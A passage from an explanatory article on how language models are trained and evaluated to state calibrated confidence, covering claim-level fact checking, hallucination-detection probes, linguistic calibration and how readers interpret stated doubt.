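| ConfTuner | A loss on the confidence number | Right or wrong |
| Separate rewards | The reward for the confidence number | Right or wrong, blended with the success rate over eight attempts |
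| Second model | The whole predictor | Right or wrong |
| Confessions | A report with its own reward | Another model's judgment |

The first four language-model methods learn from checked answers, as AlphaFold learned from experimental structures. Confessions don't need an answer key, which Barak and colleagues consider an advantage because developers can use them in all their reinforcement learning. Only the blended target gives partial credit similar to lDDT's, but it measures the question's difficulty rather than the answer's quality. None of the numerical scores applies to individual parts of an answer, whereas pLDDT gives a score for each residue.

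### Too few examples of doubt

Two studies from 2026 show how this kind of training can fail. Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how reliable its answers were under repeated sampling. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli registered the method and a stopping rule in advance.

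The registered experiment failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points. These results met the rule for stopping. To avoid teaching the model false answers, Cacioli had kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target confidence of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of when to state low confidence.

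Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, which wasn't part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, better than the 0.701 from the model's first-token probabilities. A control model trained on the same confidences in shuffled order got 0.501, so the gain didn't come from learning the format.

But the model had learned to state a confidence of either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% when it stated 95%, so both numbers were about 18 points too extreme. Its accuracy on trivia also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%, perhaps because the training examples included the model's wrong answers.

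Wang and colleagues found a similar shortage in reinforcement learning. Before training, three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model actually tries. For a confidence value i that the model states with probability πᵢ, the push towards or away from that value is

πᵢ × (expected reward for stating i − average expected reward)

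Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, but it states 95% confidence in 99 responses out of 100 and 20% in the other one. The training push towards 20% is then about 0.006. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be 0.14, or about 25 times as strong. Training does little to reinforce the accurate 20% confidence because the model so rarely states it.

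In the run with the combined reward, calibration error fell during training but AUROC didn't rise. The model had mostly shifted its stated confidence between a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To fix this, the team adds a round of ordinary training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). The team selects equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns confidence from all of them but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, which avoids the problem that Cacioli's filter was meant to prevent. This preparation lowered calibration error after training with the combined reward from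 0.145 to 0.086 on familiar mathematics sets. It also lowered the error for the four other reinforcement learning methods the team tried.

### Does the calibration carry over to other questions?

People mostly ask chatbots questions that don't resemble the training sets, so calibration learned on checkable questions may not help them. This table compares average calibration error on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question, before and after training:

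| Training | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| ConfTuner, average of three models | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Wang and colleagues, combined reward | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| The same, with preparation | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

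Every method reduced the error on unfamiliar questions, so some of the calibration carries over. But an average error of about 20 points is still large, and a model could achieve much of this reduction by stating lower confidence in every answer, without distinguishing doubtful answers from reliable ones.

The Brier score is a stricter test. A model that always stated its average accuracy on these unfamiliar sets would score about 0.25. Damani and colleagues' models scored 0.21 after training on HotpotQA and 0.28 after training on mathematics. Wang and colleagues' model scored 0.31 without the preparation and 0.23 with it. So two of the four did worse than a constant, and the other two did only modestly better. A user wouldn't know the right constant in advance, so even the worse scores could be an improvement on what the models stated before. On familiar questions, all four beat the constant.

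Average results can also hide large differences between question sets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Damani and colleagues' ordinarily trained model looked well calibrated. Its stated confidence was between 85% and 100% on every set, and it happened to be right about 90% of the time on this one.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth tested transfer most directly in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025). They trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia questions, with confidence targets based on how often a model's repeated answers to a question agreed. On new questions of the same kinds, GPT-4.1 mini's calibration error fell by 0.57 on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17, with no significant change in accuracy. Both models also improved on medical questions, legal questions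 and common misconceptions, but by less.

Steyvers and colleagues also asked the models which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. If a model has a general sense of its own reliability, it should get better at this choice as its stated confidence scores improve. Training on one task didn't reliably improve the other, but training on both together improved both. The models may have learned how to give a particular kind of confidence rating more than how to judge their answers.

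Changing only the wording seems to matter less. Li and colleagues trained Llama to state its confidence as a percentage, then asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead. Its average AUROC was 0.65, close to the 0.67 it got with percentages and better than the untrained model's 0.57. When they asked it to express doubt in its own words and had GPT-4o convert phrases such as "I'm fairly certain" into percentages, the average calibration error was 0.15, compared with 0.11 for the percentages Llama stated itself.

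Even the unfamiliar questions in these tests have answer keys. The results show that training partly carries over from trivia to law exams, but not whether it also carries over when someone describes their symptoms and asks what to do. To find out, a developer would have to collect replies to real requests, have experts grade them, and compare the grades with the model's stated confidence.

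## What would confidence for each claim in an answer require?

AlphaFold can score every residue because a protein is already divided into residues, and an experiment can show where each one is. A written answer has no fixed parts, so someone has to decide how to divide it into claims and what would make each claim correct.

The closest match to a residue is a claim, a short statement with one piece of information. A sentence is usually too large. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 claims on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it didn't. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) graded biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash both by claim and by sentence. About 72% of the claims were right,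 but only 46% of the sentences were, because one false detail can make a whole sentence wrong.

A counterpart to lDDT, which gives partial credit for being nearly right, is harder to find. Most claim checkers give only a yes or no, so a birth date that is off by a day counts the same as one off by a century. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) grades correctness on a scale such as 0 to 5, and treats both the grade and the model's confidence as probabilities spread over the scale, much like the 50 bands behind pLDDT. But it grades the whole answer, so the score doesn't show where the errors are. Giving partial credit for each claim would require a different scale of error for each kind of claim, such as dates, doses and causes.

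### Splitting an answer and checking the parts

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into claims, starting from a draft split by a language model, and other annotators looked for each claim in Wikipedia. The score is simple:

FActScore = claims that the source supports / all claims in the biography

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the team also built an automatic version, which estimated a system's overall score with an error below 2%. It can be less reliable for single claims, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in the overall score.

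SAFE, a 2024 method that *HalluLens* (2025) describes, also splits an answer into facts but checks them with Google searches. This lets it cover subjects that Wikipedia doesn't, and use more recent information.

Newer methods give the splitter more careful instructions. *TriQua* (2026) tells it to use the original question as context without splitting the question, to extract only checkable statements, and to keep "not" attached to whatever it negates. Otherwise, "the drug does not cause drowsiness" could become a claim that it does.

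Splitting an answer into claims and checking them still goes wrong. A splitter may leave two claims joined, and *CREDENCE* (2026) notes that a language model asked to repair such a claim can create new joined claims in the process. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that checkers sometimes accept a joined claim when the evidence supports only part of it. Web searches can also return evidence from the wrong date, which matters for a claim about who runs a company or what a medicine costs.

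Very small claims can lose the context that made them checkable. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". One scoring method turns each claim into a question and tests whether the model answers it consistently. But "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, since she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a different answer doesn't reveal an error. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" instead would include the expected answer in the question.

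The checker's verdicts also need checking. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 of Perplexity AI's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. Five were opinions, and the annotators had mislabeled three. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 compare 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia. It marked 20 as contradicted, and the team overturned 15 of those verdicts by hand. Relying on the automatic labels would have meant counting many correct, confident claims as overconfident errors.

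### Flagging invented names as the model writes

Splitting and searching is slow, because one sentence can produce dozens of claims that each need several searches. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, avoid this by scoring the text while the model writes it. Their unit is an entity, such as a name, date or citation, which has a definite place in the text:

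1. A model writes long answers to thousands of questions.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 searches the web and marks each entity as supported or not. Those without enough evidence count as invented.
3. A probe learns to predict these labels from the model's activations at each token.
4. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the last two digits are wrong.

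On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. Training small additions to the model along with the probe raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, reached 0.71. On medical questions that weren't in the training data, the gap was wider, at 0.91 against 0.60.

These are good results for ranking, but the probes would still produce many false alarms. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the better probe caught 72% of the invented ones. Suppose an answer contains 200 entities and 20 are invented. The probe would flag about 14 of the invented entities and 18 of the 180 supported ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

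The labels were also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. When the team planted errors in text from Wikipedia, the labelling process found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

The biggest gap is that the probe is meant to detect invented entities, while Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors connect real things wrongly. For example, a false statement that ibuprofen and warfarin are safe together names two real medicines. The probe did detect wrong answers to mathematics problems, however, which suggests that it learned to detect more than made-up names.

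Probes trained on one model also worked almost as well on text from other models, usually losing 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. They may therefore be detecting signs of falsehood that any well-trained model can pick up, more than the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) builds on this idea by using one model's activations to find where an invented passage in another model's text starts and ends. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise gives every token a score from 0 to 1.

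### Scoring whole claims

Mohri and Hashimoto's filter scored each claim by how often it reappeared in repeated answers. In the simplest method that Bouchard and colleagues tested, a smaller model estimates how likely each of ten new answers is to imply the claim:

claim confidence = (1/10) × Σ P(answer j implies the claim)

If eight of the ten clearly repeat the claim and two don't mention it, the score is about 0.8. This method did about as well as far more complicated ones. Across five models and two sets of questions, the best method's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. Calibration was poor, with an ECE rarely below 0.1.

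The scores were still useful for filtering. Deleting the less confident half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims raised the share that were right from 72% to about 90%. (Gemini also did the marking, by comparing each claim with Wikipedia.)

Repeating a question can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. In a separate test of 99 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues found that DeepSeek Flash got nine wrong and repeated four of those wrong answers in all three extra attempts.

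The model can also state a confidence for each claim as it writes. In Meyer and colleagues' biographies, DeepSeek Flash stated 92% on average for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for those it contradicted. The difference is in the right direction, but Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, and the model gave one of those at least 90%. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) combines repeated answers with the model's own checks, then recalibrates the result. This method lowered calibration error on factual questions but had failures on questions with a false premise, where a warning would be especially useful.

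Models can be trained directly to state more accurate confidence scores. *LoVeC* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning for long factual answers. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) first tried a single reward for both true claims and accurate confidence. As the model improved, most of its claims were right, so high confidence was usually rewarded, and about 95% of its stated confidence scores ended up above 0.9.

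Their solution trains confidence and accuracy separately. A checker marks each claim in an answer, and another language model changes the confidences to match the marks without changing the claims. The model then learns to prefer the corrected version. Because both versions make the same claims, it can learn only about confidence. A later stage rewards true claims but ignores the tokens that express confidence.

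With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised AUROC on a set of everyday factual requests to 0.67, from 0.54 for the original model's token probabilities. But the trained model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.195. It got 84.4% of its claims right, so stating 84.4% for every claim would have scored 0.132. On biographies, it scored 0.268, against 0.225 for a constant confidence. The confidences therefore help to rank claims, but a user shouldn't read them as probabilities.

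### Wording doubt so that readers can use it

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge a paragraph by the probabilities a reader assigns after reading it. The reader gets a related question and puts a probability on each possible answer. The paragraph is well calibrated if those probabilities are well calibrated.

Training has two stages. The base model, Llama 2 7B, first writes several paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model summarises them, expressing more confidence in claims that appear more often. Llama learns to write like these summaries. Reinforcement learning then gives it

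reward = log(probability that the reader puts on the right answer)

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the highest-scoring paragraph leads the reader to the true probabilities. One paragraph about Tay-Sachs disease gave a 70% chance that the gene responsible is HEXA and a 30% chance that it is GAA. HEXA is right, so if the reader adopted those numbers, the reward would be log(0.7), or −0.36. If GAA had been right, the reward would have been log(0.3), or −1.20. Having people read every paragraph would take too long, so a small model is used as the reader during training.

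The method also worked with human readers, whom the team told to ignore what they already knew. Their predictions had a calibration error of 0.116, compared with 0.404 when they read paragraphs from a model trained only to be accurate. Both models led readers to the right answer about 60% of the time. The comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because 0.404 is the error readers would have if they were always certain and right 59.6% of the time. A fairer baseline is the model after its first stage of training, when it already expressed doubt. Its error was 0.163, so the reward itself lowered the error by about 0.05.

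On biographies, which weren't part of the training, the calibration error for individual claims was 0.266, much lower than the accuracy-trained model's 0.601 but still large. The share of correct claims also rose, from 40% to 47%, which Band and colleagues attribute partly to vaguer claims that are easier to get right.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) separates estimating confidence from expressing it. The software calibrates a numerical score, finds five hedging phrases that match it, and has a model rewrite the answer using them. This lets a developer correct the score without retraining the model that rewrites the answer.

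### A three-sentence answer

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a medicine that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether to take ibuprofen for a sore knee. It replies: "Ibuprofen can cause bleeding in the stomach. Taking it with your warfarin would make a serious bleed more likely. You should take paracetamol instead." The confidences in this table are invented:

| Sentence | Confidence | What would count as right |
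|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding | 99% | A reliable drug reference lists this side effect |
| Taking both makes a serious bleed more likely | 95% | Similar patients bleed more often on both medicines than on warfarin alone |
| You should take paracetamol | 80% | Unclear |

Anybody can look up the fact in the first sentence. The inference in the second is harder to check, because nothing that happens to this person can show whether it is true. If they take both medicines and bleed, they might have bled anyway, and if they don't bleed, the risk may still have been higher. Ground truth can come only from comparing groups of patients, who may differ from this one in age, dose or illness. The inference also relies on the fact that warfarin slows clotting, which the reply doesn't mention, so a splitter that works only from the text would give that fact no score.

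The 80% on the advice could mean the share of pharmacists who would recommend paracetamol, which a developer can check by asking them. It could also mean the chance that paracetamol will ease the pain, and the person will soon find out whether it does. But what the person should do also depends on how much pain they would accept to avoid a small risk of serious harm. Two people with the same knee pain and the same facts might weigh this differently, and no measurement would show that one of them was wrong, so that part of the advice gives a developer nothing to check the 80% against.

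An assistant could instead split the advice into claims with a ground truth, such as how the two painkillers compare on bleeding and pain relief, and give a confidence for each. It could still recommend paracetamol, but it would explain which preference the recommendation assumes.

### Why accurate claim scores don't give a score for the whole answer

Small risks add up across claims just as they do across the steps of a long task: if 20 independent claims are each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. Claims in real answers are rarely independent, which can change this figure a great deal. In every row below, each claim is right 95% of the time and the average answer contains one error:

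| How errors occur in a 20-claim biography | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|
| Exactly one claim is wrong in every biography | 0% |
| Each claim fails independently | 36% |
| In 4% of biographies the model describes a namesake and gets everything wrong; otherwise claims fail independently | 78% |
| All 20 claims are right or wrong together | 95% |

A user who saw 95% beside every claim couldn't tell these cases apart. The distinction matters most when a single error would ruin the result, as in instructions for wiring a plug.

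Min and colleagues found some signs that claims depend on one another. In all three systems, claims near the end of a biography were wrong more often than those near the start. They suggest that earlier errors lead to later ones, although biographies also tend to begin with well-known facts such as a person's nationality. Some claims became irrelevant because an earlier claim they depended on was false.

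A score for the whole answer therefore needs its own check against whole answers. Conformal filtering does this when it deletes claims to meet an error target for the entire reply. Averaging the claim scores helps predict how many errors an answer contains, but not whether it contains any. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests on biographies, the best averages had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 with the share of claims that were right, depending on the model.

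### Where ground truth comes from

Most of the results above concern claims that someone can compute or look up. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain few debatable statements. The teams led by Bouchard and Band removed subjective claims before calculating their claim-level figures, and Meyer and colleagues left out advice. The published numbers therefore describe only the most checkable parts of long answers, and they would be the same if a chatbot's advice were much better or worse calibrated.

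For forecasts, the ground truth arrives later. If a model gives a 70% chance that a bridge will open by June, everyone will know the answer in July, and a few hundred such forecasts are enough to measure calibration. The answers also can't already be in the training data. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses forecasts to study how models' stated probabilities relate to what probes can read from their activations. But the wait can be long, as when someone asks whether to fix their mortgage rate for ten years and can't check the answer until the term ends.

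Experts disagree on some questions that the evidence may never settle, such as why several Bronze Age kingdoms collapsed around 1200 BC. FActScore doesn't suit such questions because it assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. A model could still predict what share of historians would accept a given explanation, and a survey could check the prediction. The model should label that number as a forecast of opinion, because experts can agree and still be wrong.

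Questions of value have no ground truth even in principle, or at least none that a developer could use to mark an answer. Whether to take a better-paid job far from ageing parents depends partly on facts about salaries, flights and the parents' health. Claims about those facts can each have a confidence score, but a judgment about how much the money should matter compared with the visits can't. A percentage on the final recommendation would look just like one on a flight time, but nobody could ever find out whether it was calibrated.

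### What readers understand

Even an accurate score is useful only if readers notice it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people in the United States. Participants read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They didn't see the model's confidence, which the team calculated from token probabilities.

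| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than guessing, even though the models had useful information about which answers were wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, which the first two models answered, readers also generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. These models are old, but it is still familiar to see explanations that are fluent and equally assured whether right or wrong, as theirs were.

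Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A", a difference too small to be evidence of an effect. Readers may therefore trust a chatbot's three-paragraph answer more just because it is long.

Readers did respond to expressions of doubt. They were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was an analysis of existing ratings, so it doesn't show how people would respond after weeks of using an assistant that always chose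 its words this way.

It's less clear whether numbers would work better than words. Numbers are easier to check, because a phrase such as "fairly sure" has to be translated into a probability before anyone can measure its calibration. Band and colleagues did this using a list of phrases and the probabilities that people in an earlier study had attached to them. The readers in their study saw a mixture of numbers and phrases, and Steyvers and colleagues tested only phrases, so neither study shows which is better. Meyer and colleagues warn that a precise number can make people trust an answer too much, even if the numbers are well calibrated on average.

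Highlighting would be the closest match to AlphaFold's colours. Obeso and colleagues illustrate their probe with text in which suspicious words have a yellow background that gets stronger as the score rises. They tested the probe but not the display, so their work isn't evidence that highlighting would help readers. The display leaves words with a score below 0.4 unmarked, which could make them look reliable. It also can't mark an omission, such as a missing warning about a third medicine.

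In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, matching a model's wording to its confidence didn't make people's final answers more accurate. Participants rated the model's answer to a multiple-choice question and then gave their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants didn't know enough about the subject to correct the model, so learning that an answer was doubtful could help only if they had another source to check.
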